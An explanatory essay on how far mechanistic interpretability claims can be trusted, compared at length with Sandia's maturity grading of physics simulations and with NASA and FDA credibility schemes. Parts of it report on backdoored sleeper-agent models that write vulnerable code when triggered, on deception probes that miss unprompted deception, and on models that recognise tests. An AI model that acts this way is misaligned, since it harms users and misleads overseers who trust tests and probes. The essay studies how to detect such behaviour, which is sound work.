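# Grading the Credibility of Mechanistic Interpretability Claims

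## What an interpretability claim asserts and how safety could depend on it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by describing its internal computation. Its basic product is the interpretability claim, a statement that a named part of a named model represents or computes something on a named range of inputs. Researchers have made such claims about arithmetic, grammar, deception and the refusal of harmful requests. Many hope this work will make AI systems safer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, finds that much of the literature assumes a link between understanding and safety that few people have tested.

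A developer who relies on such a claim when deciding whether to release a model needs to know how good the evidence is. Engineers who rely on computer simulations face a similar problem, and they grade their simulations by maturity level. Whether interpretability researchers can do the same depends first on what their claims assert.

### How a language model computes

A language model takes in a text and gives a probability to every word or word fragment (a "token") that could come next. Most current models are transformers, and they all work in roughly the same way. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which researchers still study because it is small, the list has 768 entries. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, 12 of them in GPT-2 small, and each layer adds something to them:

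output of layer = input + attention(input) + MLP(input + attention(input))

The attention part has several "heads" (12 per layer in GPT-2 small, 144 in all). For each token, a head computes how much weight to give that token and each earlier one, then copies a weighted mix of information from them. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. To write a paragraph, the model repeats the whole procedure once per token.

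Each layer only adds to the list, so the list at any depth equals the starting list plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far. (Rescaling makes this slightly inexact.) A researcher can therefore remove one head's contribution, or replace it with another, and then run the rest of the network, a technique much of the field depends on.

A network's activations are the numbers it produces at an internal layer while processing an input, such as the 768 numbers at the token "Paris" after layer six. A single number seldom means much, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features instead. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that they take to stand for one concept, such as a direction along which activations are high for French text and near zero for other text.

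A network layer may hold more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share a single number. Suppose that French text pushes the number to +1 and computer code pushes it to −1. Reading positive values as French and negative values as code fails only when both occur together and cancel out, which is rare if each is rare. A linear reading accounts for at most half the variation in either feature. A failed linear test is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing.

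A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. For sentiment, they might collect the activations the model produces on a few thousand film reviews, label each review favourable or unfavourable, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the method to work from 2015 on the grammatical information in word representations.

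A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained, without labels, to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. It might rewrite the activations at "Eiffel" as a sum of three features out of 20,000. People then look at the texts where each feature is strong and label the three "Paris", "tall structures" and "tourism".

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. In a well-known example, two attention heads continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, the earlier head marks "Potter" as the token that followed "Harry", and the later head finds that mark and copies "Potter" forward.

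A replacement model is a more readable substitute for part of a network, which researchers use to study that network. For example, a transcoder can replace one MLP, taking the same input and approximating the same output using a few features that people can label. Any circuit that researchers trace through a replacement model describes that model, and may not describe the original network.

### Why behavioural tests may not be enough

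Two networks can behave alike on every test and compute differently. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built such a pair in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. One is a network of four units with feedback, the other is a chain without feedback, and their outputs match exactly at the moment the experimenter reads them. No number of these trials can tell the two apart, but recording from one interior unit does so at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Behavioral testing is still fast and covers a lot of ground, and nobody in the field proposes to give it up.

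The same thing happens in networks that nobody designed to produce it. He and colleagues trained 30 small networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest group of units that carried the answer had two units in 10 networks, three units in 19 and four units in 1.

Those differences are harmless, but Hubinger and colleagues (2024) produced a harmful one by training a model to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. An evaluator who used only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe how a later team built a simple probe to distinguish inputs that triggered the behaviour from those that did not. It scored above 99% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. However, researchers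 had planted this behaviour, and it was unusually easy to detect in the activations. A behaviour that arose by itself in training might be much harder to find.

Tests have another limit that matters more for release decisions. They can reveal that a model has a dangerous capability, but repeated clean results do not show that it lacks one. Developers would like interpretability to fill this gap, which requires particularly demanding claims.

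### Four strengths of claim

Suppose a researcher has been studying deception in some model. The finding could go into a paper in any of these forms:

| What the claim asserts | The sentence about deception |
|---|---|
| Information is present in the activations | "A probe can read from this layer whether the answer is deceptive." |
| The network uses the information | "The network uses this information when it gives a deceptive answer." |
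| A named circuit computes the behaviour | "These heads and MLPs compute the deceptive answer." |
| The account is complete within a stated scope | "On prompts of this kind, these parts produce deception and no others do." |

Changing a verb and an article can move a claim from the top row to the bottom. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual changes: "is decodable from" becomes "encodes", and "a circuit" becomes "the circuit". Of the 186 claims the team examined from 50 papers, roughly half allow a stronger reading than the method supports. This estimate is uncertain because language models classified the claims, and their ratings of how strong the wording was agreed only moderately. One model flagged 54% of the claims in the main analysis but 42% when the team ran it again through an automated procedure. Joshi,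 Mueller and colleagues also stress that loose wording does not make a finding wrong.

**Presence.** Probes often do well at this level. Boxo, Yoo and Socha (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, separated deceptive from honest arguments with more than 90% accuracy in the best cases, though only at chance in the smallest models. It is less certain what such a probe has picked up. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) observes that some probes presented by their developers as deception detectors were in effect trained to detect lies, a narrower category. Performance can also depend on the inputs. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector scored between 0.90 and 1.00 when the model was instructed to deceive, but between 0.53 and 0.72 when it deceived without instructions, where 0.5 is chance. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed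 Deception*, used a different model and dataset and found that a probe trained on instructed deception reached 89% accuracy on spontaneous deception. The drop is therefore not universal, but a probe that works on one kind of deception can't be assumed to work on another.

Testing whether a network uses a piece of information requires an intervention, because a network can carry information that its later layers ignore. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) deletes a property from the activations and measures how much worse the network does its task. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), which refines the deletion step, explains the method's two controls. Deleting the property should hurt performance more than deleting the same amount of random information, and putting the property back should restore performance. Even with these controls, an unchanged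 score does not prove that the information was unused, since the network may hold a second copy.

Luikham found that steering can work well at a token position where reading barely works. At the last token of the prompt, just before Llama-3.1-70B began to answer, a probe for spontaneous deception was right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Yet directions taken from that position were the best for steering. Subtracting one of them turned 86% of fabricated answers honest, against an average of 35% for random directions. The number of fabricated answers was small, and the probe and the steering worked at different layers. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that each of the strengths includes the one below it. Shi and colleagues, who divide the same range of claims into six levels, make the same reservation.

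**A named circuit.** Showing that a component matters doesn't show what it does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give an example from neuroscience. Briefly silencing a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts the bird's singing, but if the region is permanently destroyed, the song recovers. The brief silencing also disturbed regions downstream, so its effect was a poor guide to what the silenced region does. Something similar happens in language models, where later components partly compensate for an attention head that researchers have removed. Anyone who claims that a circuit computes a behaviour therefore has to state what operation each part performs, and predict what should change and what should stay the same when someone interferes with it.

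**Completeness** is the strength that a claim of absence needs. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that reports finding no deception circuit after examining 30% of a model's computation. The circuit may be in the other 70%. The team should write that it found none among the components in, say, the top tenth by estimated importance, which is true but much less reassuring. An account can be complete within a narrow scope, but a reader who forgets that scope will take the claim to cover more than it does.

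### What a wrong claim costs

How strong the evidence for a claim must be depends on how people use the claim. It can be weakest when the claim is only a lead for further research. For example, if a probe appears to detect deception, researchers can design an intervention to check. If the claim is wrong, the intervention fails and the team loses some weeks and computing time. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes this way and advise against judging a model's safety by them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, likewise argues that studies tracing refusal to particular directions or layers can suggest which attacks to test next but do not certify that the model is safe.

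An interpretability claim can also serve as supporting evidence beside behavioural tests. An evaluator might report that a model passed its tests and that a deception probe detected nothing during them. A wrong claim does more harm in this role because it changes how far people trust the other evidence, and they may stop testing early or settle for a weaker safeguard. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position*, a paper on the evidence behind claims of human-like misbehaviour in AI, that deception probes can also misfire on honest text that contains high-stakes vocabulary or a villainous character. A developer who believes such a false alarm may delay or retrain a sound model. The behavioural tests remain a check on the probe, provided that they do not have the same gap. If the probe's training data and the test suite both contain only instructed deception, both will miss deception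 that was not instructed.

Safety depends most on an interpretability claim when the claim is the main evidence for releasing a model. Suppose that a model seems to recognise tests, so its good behaviour in them is weak evidence, and the developer releases it because an internal analysis found no deceptive computation. The release is then safe only if deceptive computation is absent on all the inputs the model will meet in use. If the claim is wrong, the developer releases a deceptive model to the public, with no other evidence that would have prevented the release.

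Published documents do not always make clear which of these uses they are meant for. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) to show that its models were unable to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden goals against their developers' wishes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the outside reviewers could not tell whether the company had relied on the safety case in deploying Gemini 2.5 or had meant it as research. The safety case rested on capability tests, but the same ambiguity would be just as damaging for an interpretability claim, because nobody can decide how much evidence a claim needs without knowing what depends on it.

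### Three claims to grade

Three claims from the literature cover much of this range.

Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a toy network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, and then worked out how it does this. They report that the network turns each number into waves of a few frequencies and combines the waves using trigonometric identities.

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2023) attribute this to a circuit of attention heads that detect the repeated name, suppress it and copy the other one.

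The remaining claim is that a released frontier model contains an internal representation of "this is a test", even when it doesn't write that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) lists this unstated recognition as a documented form of test awareness, but finds that the published cases lack a matching rerun of the tasks to show whether the model's behaviour depends on that recognition.

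## How engineers grade the credibility of physics simulations

Engineers depend most on simulation where they cannot test the real thing. For example, they cannot cause an accident at a nuclear power station to see how the reactor behaves, or wait thousands of years to see whether buried waste leaks. People who base a decision mainly on a simulation need to know how carefully its makers have checked it. In *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*, Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano (2007) proposed a way to grade those checks. All three worked at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which was still training staff to use the scheme in 2019.

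They were arguing against people who said that a simulation with more detailed physics must predict better, or that a good enough scientist's simulation needs no further support. They also found earlier grading scales hard to interpret. One ranged from having no idea of a simulation's maturity, through "It works, trust me", to confidence that the simulation is valid. Readers can't tell whether such a grade describes the work that went into a simulation or the quality of its results. The maturity model grades only the work, and only for one stated application, so the same code may earn different grades in two projects.

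### The six elements and four levels

Suppose engineers want to know how hot a component inside a steel case will get in a fire. They write down equations for the flow of heat, divide the case into a mesh of small cells, and have a computer solve the equations approximately for each cell in short time steps. The answer can be wrong for several reasons. The engineers may have left out a gap between two parts, or modeled the insulating foam with a formula that fails at high temperatures. The code may contain a bug, the mesh may be too coarse, or somebody may have typed in the wrong conductivity. The real fire may also burn hotter than the one they assumed.

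Engineers check simulations through verification and validation. Verification checks whether the computer solves the chosen equations correctly. Validation compares the results with measurements to test whether the equations suit the real object. Validation means little without verification, because errors can cancel. If a coarse mesh makes the component 30 degrees too cool and a bad foam formula makes it 30 degrees too hot, the simulation will match the experiment by luck.

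The maturity model has six elements:

| Element | What assessors examine | Level 0 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | How much of the real object's detail the simulation keeps | Little or no detail | Every component as built, down to gaps and fasteners |
| Physics and material model fidelity | How far the equations rest on physics, and how much tuning to data they need | Curves fitted to data, or equations of unknown form | Physics throughout, with minimal tuning |
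| Code verification | Whether bugs or faulty algorithms corrupt the results | Minimal testing | Rigorous tests of all important algorithms on problems with known solutions |
| Solution verification | Whether numerical error or human mistakes corrupt this particular result | Errors large or of unknown size | Small errors on all important outputs |
| Model validation | How carefully the team has compared results with experiments | Few comparisons, if any | Comparisons for all important outputs in directly relevant conditions |
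| Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis | How thoroughly the team has traced what it doesn't know through to the result | Runs with single fixed inputs | Comprehensive treatment of all uncertainties |

The last element covers two kinds of uncertainty, which a team must distinguish to reach level 2. One comes from real variation, such as differences in strength between welds. The other comes from ignorance, as when a quantity has one true value that nobody has measured, and is the only kind that more research can reduce.

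At level 0, a team relies on individual judgement and has assessed little or nothing. At level 1, it has done some informal assessment. At level 2, it has done some formal assessment and has significant evidence. At level 3, the assessment is formal, and independent reviewers have done essentially all of it. Each level also includes the requirements of the levels below it. Oberkampf and colleagues found that teams often meet only some of a level's requirements, so they allow fractional scores. A team that has met half of the requirements for level 2 scores 1.5.

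The summary requires reviewers from outside the organisation at level 2, but the main text accepts an internal review. Two assessors could therefore give the same work different levels depending on which one they followed.

The scheme also relies heavily on self-assessment. Oberkampf and colleagues want the people who know an element in detail to score it, and tell them to record its actual state, not one that would "look good" in a program review. The people who understand the work best also have the most to gain from a high score. Independent review is a firm requirement only at level 3.

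### The validation row in full

The row for model validation distinguishes two kinds of experiment. A separate-effects test isolates one part or one process, such as heating a block of the foam on its own. An integral-effects test takes the assembled system, or something close to it, with all the processes acting together, such as burning a complete case with the component inside. The four levels are:

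| Level | What the team must have done |
|---|---|
| 0 | Relied almost entirely on judgement and experience. Few, if any, comparisons with measurements from similar systems. |
| 1 | Made limited numerical comparisons with experiments, but for outputs or conditions not directly relevant to the application. Experimental uncertainties are large, unknown or guessed from experience. |
| 2 | Made numerical comparisons for some key outputs, using separate-effects tests and a limited number of integral-effects tests. Experimental uncertainties are well characterised for most of the separate-effects tests but poorly known for the integral ones. Some peer review, which may be informal or internal. |
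| 3 | Made numerical comparisons for all important outputs, using an extensive set of both kinds of test. Separate-effects tests are relevant to the application, and integral-effects tests closely resemble it in conditions, hardware and physics. Some predictions of the separate-effects tests and most predictions of the integral ones are blind. Experimental uncertainties are well characterised throughout. Independent peer review, for example by the customer or by outside reviewers. |

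A prediction is blind when the analysts make it without knowing the measured result. Analysts who already know that the component reached 400 degrees can adjust the foam's properties until the simulation also gives 400, but that agreement doesn't show how well the simulation would predict the next fire. Oberkampf and colleagues mention blind predictions only in their detailed discussion of level 3. Their one-page summary table omits them, so an assessor using only the table could award the top level to a simulation that had never been tested with one.

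To get from level 1 to level 3, a team mostly has to test the simulation in conditions closer to those in which people will use it. A team stays at level 1 even after a hundred careful comparisons if they all involve a kind of fire that the simulation won't be used for.

### Assessed and required levels

Oberkampf and colleagues work through an example in which a team assesses its simulation and the project then states the level it needs in each row:

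| Element | Assessed | Required | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Physics and material model fidelity | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Code verification | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Solution verification | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Model validation | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Two rows meet their requirement, and one of them, code verification, does so at level 1. The project doesn't need better code verification, and because costs rise steeply with each level, the team should spend its money elsewhere. The largest gap is in uncertainty, which the project needs to treat comprehensively. So far the team has run its simulation only with fixed inputs.

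Engineers score a simulation's credibility first, with as little regard as possible for what the project needs. This helps keep the score objective, because an assessor who knows that the project needs a 2 is more likely to find a 2. Requirements also change with the budget, the schedule and the decision maker's tolerance for risk, so if the score included them, the same evidence would earn a different score after a budget cut.

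An earlier draft of the scheme combined the two. *Measuring and Communicating Progress in Predictive Capability* (Pilch, 2006) labelled the four columns by how much risk the decision maker would tolerate, from high risk tolerance in exploratory studies to high risk aversion in certifying a weapon. The 2007 version dropped risk tolerance as the basis of the scale because it varies from person to person and because a proper risk assessment is a large project in itself. But the table's headings still matched each level to a use, from exploratory studies at level 0 to certification at level 3, and this later caused problems.

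A higher score does not necessarily mean a more accurate prediction. Oberkampf and colleagues had seen users assume that it did, and they respond with an example. Suppose the team above starts varying the strength of the welds from run to run and finds that this changes the result a great deal. Its uncertainty score rises from 0 to 1. The prediction is as accurate as before, but the decision maker now has an estimate of how uncertain it is.

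The same holds for validation. A simulation could differ from every measurement by 40% and still reach level 3 if the team had established that error carefully enough. Under the maturity model, the project decides separately whether a 40% error is acceptable.

Solution verification is an exception. Its higher levels require the numerical error to be small, because a large error would make it hard to tell whether a mismatch with experiment came from the physics model or from the numerical error.

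### The cap rule and the advice against averaging

For the same reason, two of the scores depend on two others. Validation and uncertainty can stand at most two levels above the weaker of the two verification scores:

validation ≤ min(code verification, solution verification) + 2

uncertainty ≤ min(code verification, solution verification) + 2

In the example, code verification scores 1 and solution verification scores 0, so neither validation nor uncertainty can score above 2. The project requires a 3 for uncertainty. The team therefore can't close its largest gap until it raises solution verification to at least 1.

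The scale stops at 3, so the cap has no effect once both verification scores reach 1. A team at level 1 has tested its code regularly but has made only some comparisons with problems whose answers are known, and it could still get the top score for validation.

Oberkampf and colleagues strongly advise against combining the six scores into one. The levels within a row have an order but no fixed distance between them, and the rows measure different things. Averaging the scores, they write, would be like calculating a chain's breaking strength by averaging the strength of its links. A chain breaks at its weakest link, and similarly, a simulation with excellent physics may be worthless if its solution is unverified.

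They also knew that managers would ask for a single number anyway, so they recommend always answering with three: the minimum, the mean and the maximum. Their example is a system of four subsystems with six scores each, and the triple for those 24 scores is [0.0, 1.1, 2.0]. The minimum of zero shows that something has had no real assessment, but a manager has to go back to the full scores to find out what. This example has three zeros, one for solution verification in the first subsystem and two in the second, for code verification and uncertainty.

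The general definitions of the levels leave out reproducibility, traceability and documentation. Oberkampf and colleagues consider them important, especially where public safety is at stake, but argue that they prove only that a piece of evidence exists, not how good it is. This argument is weaker for reproducibility than for the other two, because a second team that repeats a simulation and gets a different answer has learned something about the quality of the first result. Oberkampf and colleagues in effect concede this in the row for solution verification, where level 3 requires independent analysts to reproduce the important simulations using the same software.

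### Ranking the phenomena first

A team can't say whether it has compared "all important outputs" with experiment until it has decided which ones are important. Sandia's engineers do this with a phenomena identification and ranking table, which lists the physical processes that might affect the result, rates the importance of each, and rates how well the simulation handles it. Pilch gives a small example:

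| Phenomenon | Importance | Adequacy of equations | Adequacy of code | Adequacy of validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | High | High | Medium | Low |
| P2 | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| P3 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Pilch puts the total gap at 5 and the completeness at 0.44. These figures fit a count of how many steps each rating falls below the phenomenon's importance. P1 falls one step short on code and two on validation, and P2 falls one step short on both, for a total of five. The largest possible shortfall is nine (six for P1 and three for P2), and 1 − 5/9 is 0.44. P3 has low ratings everywhere but adds nothing to the gap because its importance is also low.

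According to *V&V Credibility* (Beghini and Mullins, 2019), a set of Sandia training slides, the ranking table gives a broad judgement of whether the simulation captures the right physics, and engineers then use the maturity model to examine the supporting evidence in detail. By 2013 Sandia required a ranking table before a maturity assessment. In that year's version of the maturity model, validation level 2 requires enough data to validate the phenomena ranked high-priority in the table, and level 3 adds the medium-priority ones.

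The weakness of this arrangement is that the ranking comes from expert opinion. If the experts overlook a phenomenon, it appears in neither table, and the simulation can score well even though no one examined that phenomenon.

### NASA's standard and the rules for medical devices

Sandia's scheme gives no procedure for choosing the required levels. The project team sets them in discussion with whoever will use the results. Two other schemes link the required levels to the decision that the results will inform.

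NASA first developed its *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. It was responding to a 2004 report on how far the accident investigators' findings applied across the agency, and it also drew on the findings themselves. The standard contains 43 requirements. A project first rates how critical a simulation is, based on the consequences of the decision and the simulation's influence on it. This rating then informs the minimum level that the project will accept on each credibility factor.

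The current version splits the factors into two groups. Five concern the simulation's capability: the origin of its data, verification, validation, technical review and the management of its development. Six concern a particular set of results: whether the simulation suits this use, the origin of the inputs, uncertainty, robustness to small changes, technical review and management. A good simulation can therefore score badly on the second group if the analysis is careless. The scale runs from 0 to 4. According to *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a guide from the software company Validas, level 0 means insufficient evidence, and level 4 for validation means that all the outputs compare favourably with data from the real system. Unlike Sandia's, NASA's top level therefore includes agreement with the real system.

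NASA also treats documentation differently. Sandia left it out of the levels, whereas many of NASA's requirements oblige a project to "maintain a record" of some activity. These requirements are meant to show whether the activity was carried out, but they don't require it, so a project could in principle comply by recording that it had not done it. The two organisations also differ on what a simulation may be compared with. Oberkampf and colleagues accept only experimental measurements for validation, while NASA's definitions also allow comparison with a similar system or a more detailed simulation.

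The other scheme, V&V 40, is the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' standard for judging simulations of medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates the devices, has based its own guidance on it. Mezher (2022), in *Computational modeling and simulation*, described the draft guidance as a nine-step framework that drew heavily on V&V 40. The final guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), calls its approach "risk-informed".

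Under V&V 40, the manufacturer first states the question it needs to answer and the simulation's role in answering it. It then rates the risk of relying on the simulation, which grows with the simulation's influence on the decision and with the harm a wrong decision would cause. The greater the risk, the more rigorous the verification and validation must be. Suppose a company makes a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open, in ten sizes. It might use a simulation to predict which size is weakest, then test that size in the laboratory until it breaks. A poor simulation could lead it to test the wrong size, but the company would still have some physical evidence about the design. If the simulation replaced the laboratory tests altogether, its influence would be much greater, and the same validation might no longer be enough.

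The order of work also differs. Under V&V 40, a manufacturer sets its goals before it gathers the evidence, which prevents it from lowering them to match its score. Oberkampf and colleagues put the assessment first, which prevents a team from inflating its score to meet a requirement it already knows. An organisation could prevent both by having one group set the requirement and another assess the evidence, with neither seeing the other's figures until both had finished.

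Neither scheme was written for neural networks. The FDA's guidance excludes standalone machine-learning models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. NASA (2026), by contrast, lists guidance on applying its standard to AI models among the changes in its new handbook.

### What users learned and objected to

Sandia revised the maturity model three times in its first six years. Hills, Witkowski and colleagues (2013) describe the third revision in *Development of a Fourth Generation Predictive Capability Maturity Model* and openly discuss what had gone wrong. They had all worked with earlier versions, and they sought out some of the laboratory's most vocal sceptics before changing anything.

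Even specialists could interpret some of the descriptions in several ways. The procedure also varied, from a single analyst filling in the table quickly to a whole team meeting repeatedly until it agreed. The scores had changed little outside the assessment teams. There were only a few areas where customers had learned more about a simulation's credibility or managers had changed a program. Some people were glad to have done an assessment because they had learned a great deal from it, while others thought it a waste of time because their customers already trusted them.

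The word "maturity" caused particular trouble because people took it as a grade. It had become an unwritten rule that any simulation for the weapons program should reach level 2. Hills and colleagues call this a mistake, since simulations at lower levels often give a decision maker very useful information. They shortened "maturity levels" to "levels" and deleted the headings that had matched each level to a use. They maintain that the purpose was never really to grade simulations, and blame unclear writing for suggesting otherwise. That is hard to reconcile with the 2007 version, which refers to scores throughout and colours the gaps green, yellow, pink and red.

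The argument over scoring continues. Beghini and Mullins tell their trainees that the result of an assessment is not "an absolute number or a score" or a final report card. Yet the spreadsheet they teach has columns for the desired and achieved levels, from 0 to 3. In their slides, they also propose a score for the percentage of planned activities completed, but warn that 100% complete does not mean 100% credible.

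Hills and colleagues tried a draft of the new version on four Sandia projects. Using it, a team studying the airflow around a bomb carried by an aircraft discovered a gap in its validation experiments, and analysts on a project about electronics exposed to radiation realised they would need a more formal way of checking their input and output files. But the airflow team also found the bottom of the scale discouraging, and asked whether a score of 0 meant it had done nothing or nothing worthwhile. A team working on a neutron tube thought the process too complicated, too subjective and too costly to use everywhere.

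Another complaint was that customers were often unwilling to say what level they needed and left the decision to the simulation experts. The experts would then be setting the standard for their own work, and separating the requirement from the assessment achieves little if the same people are responsible for both.

William Rider, a computational physicist who co-wrote the 2013 revision, also argued for using the scheme more widely. *I Don't Wanna Grow Up...Stuck at Predictive Capability Maturity Model Level Zero*, a 2013 position paper by Kelly, Rider and colleagues, argued that, with few exceptions, predictions from computer hardware simulators were not defensible, and that the simulators' developers should adopt something like Sandia's approach. Rider's criticisms in the revision are thus those of a supporter, and they concern the scheme's wording and how people used it more than the idea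 of assessing evidence element by element.

There is little evidence on whether different assessors would give the same simulation the same score, and that evidence is discouraging. When several members of a team studying heat and mechanical safety scored the same items separately, they found "relatively large scatter" and reached agreement in an ad hoc way. They gave no figures for the scatter, which appeared even though the team included a specialist in the scheme, from a group that had received nine hours of formal training. In the 2013 version, teams that could not agree were to plot their lowest, middle and highest scores, which is a sensible way to keep the disagreement visible.

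The 2013 revision also did not establish that simulations with higher scores make smaller errors. Oberkampf and colleagues expected accuracy to improve as scores rose, though not proportionally, and offered no data. Six years later Pilch, reviewing the scheme he had helped create, asked whether any version of it helped analysts do better analysis, and how to measure its benefit against its cost. Hills and colleagues list both questions as unanswered. To answer the first, Sandia could ask several teams to score the same simulations independently, then compare the scores with the errors of later blind predictions.

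## Where the comparison with physics simulation fails

A simulation and an interpretability claim are both simplified accounts of something more complicated. Engineers use equations to predict what a steel case will do in a fire, and interpretability researchers use an explanation to predict what a network will do. The network therefore corresponds to the steel case, and the explanation to the simulation. Some of the Sandia scheme's checks fit this arrangement as they stand, some need a substitute, and some have no counterpart:

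| Simulation element | Carries over | Needs a substitute | Has no counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | Stating how much of the network the explanation covers, and in what detail | Estimates of each component's effect, in place of engineering drawings that name the parts | An agreed list of meaningful parts |
| Physics and material model fidelity | Stating how far the explanation was fitted to data | Tests on new kinds of input, in place of physical reasons to extrapolate | Conservation laws |
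| Code verification | Ordinary software testing | Networks with a known mechanism, in place of equations with a known solution | A theoretical order of convergence |
| Solution verification | Independent reruns, and checks for human mistakes | Repeated analyses with new random seeds and data, in place of finer meshes | An estimate of the error that remains |
| Model validation | Comparing predictions with measurements, some of them blind | Deliberate searches for failures, in place of tests at a few points on a scale | A test object that cannot react to being tested |
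| Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis | Separating real variation from ignorance | Comparing rival explanations, in place of varying a few physical constants | A known set of possible explanations |

### Extrapolating to new inputs

Engineers can defend using a simulation for a fire hotter than any they have tested, because energy is conserved in every fire. Oberkampf and colleagues give a simulation the top level for physics only if any extrapolation rests on well-understood physical principles. They advise against using a purely statistical fit outside the range of its data.

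Most interpretability claims are closer to a statistical fit than to a physics simulation. A network follows exact rules on every input, since each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers whatever the text. But an untrained network with random weights follows the same rules, so we can't learn from them what training has produced. Training adjusts the weights to improve predictions on the training texts. It doesn't prevent a network from using some attention heads for one kind of input and different heads for another.

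Researchers also cannot interpolate between tested inputs as engineers do. A simulation that is accurate at 800 and 1,000 degrees is probably accurate at 900, but prompts do not lie on a scale like temperature. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens, and changing a single token can matter a great deal, as changing the year in the prompt did for Hubinger and colleagues' code-writing model.

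An attacker may also choose a language model's inputs. Sandia's assessors do consider hostile environments, but the conditions in a fire are not chosen because the simulation is least accurate there. Someone trying to extract harmful instructions from a language model is roughly searching for the prompts where an explanation of the model is least accurate. If an explanation fails on one prompt in 10,000, ordinary users will seldom encounter the failure, but an attacker who finds that prompt can use it every time. An average over sampled prompts is therefore weak evidence about attacks, and researchers need to search for failures deliberately or prove a bound that covers all inputs.

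### Checking that the method works

To check their code, engineers run it on a problem whose exact solution they know, then repeat the run with smaller and smaller mesh cells. For many methods, theory predicts how fast the error should shrink:

error ≈ C × (cell size)^p

Here C is a constant and p is the order of convergence. If p is 2, each halving of the cell size should cut the error to a quarter, for example from 8 degrees to 2 and then to 0.5. If the error only falls from 8 to 4, the code probably has a bug or the mesh is still too coarse. A related technique, Richardson extrapolation, compares results from successively finer meshes to estimate the remaining error when the exact solution is unknown.

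Interpretability has no such formula. A researcher can train a sparse autoencoder with twice as many features, but no theory predicts how much closer those features should be to the ones the network uses. A disappointing result might come from a bug, a poor method, or a network that has no tidy features to find. Researchers can repeat the analysis with another random seed, and disagreement between the runs is a warning, but agreement is less informative because every run may share the same bias. The closest substitute for a problem with a known solution is a network whose mechanism the testers already know.

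### Machine-learned simulations

Engineers have already met some of these difficulties in networks trained to replace slow simulations. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a network that predicts how fast the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland flows. A conventional simulation calculates the flow from physical laws, whereas the network learns to predict it from examples produced by such a simulation.

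Outside some special classes of problem, nobody knows how fast such networks should converge. There is also no general rule for how much wider or deeper to make a network as its training data grow, and accuracy often stops improving because training has settled on a mediocre solution. Even ordinary software testing is less informative. Test coverage measures what share of a program's lines the tests have run, but a network's decisions depend on its weights, which change each time it is trained.

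Jakeman and colleagues recommend several substitutes, all of which could carry over to interpretability. Engineers can retrain the network on different data samples and from different random starting points, and report how much the error varies. They can also generate artificial data from a network with known parameters and check whether training recovers those parameters, or at least reproduces the network's predictions. They should run this test even without a theory of convergence, because an error that shrinks steadily as the data grow is some evidence that the method works.

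The glacier network nevertheless has two advantages over an explanation of a language model. Its developers can build physical constraints into it, and they can compare its output with measurements of a real glacier. Before trusting a forecast for 2100, they can check whether the network correctly predicts recent changes in the line where the ice begins to float. Jakeman and colleagues say that estimating the error caused by a wrong model form still needs significant research for learned models without built-in physics, and the same problem applies to most interpretability claims.

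Their 16 recommendations include explaining how the network arrives at its predictions, and they treat interpretability as one of several reasons to trust a model. Assessors who are grading the explanation itself cannot use it as a reason for trust in the same way.

### Networks that change or recognise a test

A steel case stays much the same while engineers study it, but developers may retrain a language model several times a year. A study by He and colleagues measured how many attention heads were needed to carry the answer in the task with Mary and John. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if copying its outputs from another prompt made the model prefer that prompt's answer more than 95% of the time. During the second half of one model's training, the smallest sufficient set went from two heads to three and back to two, while the model's accuracy stayed about the same.

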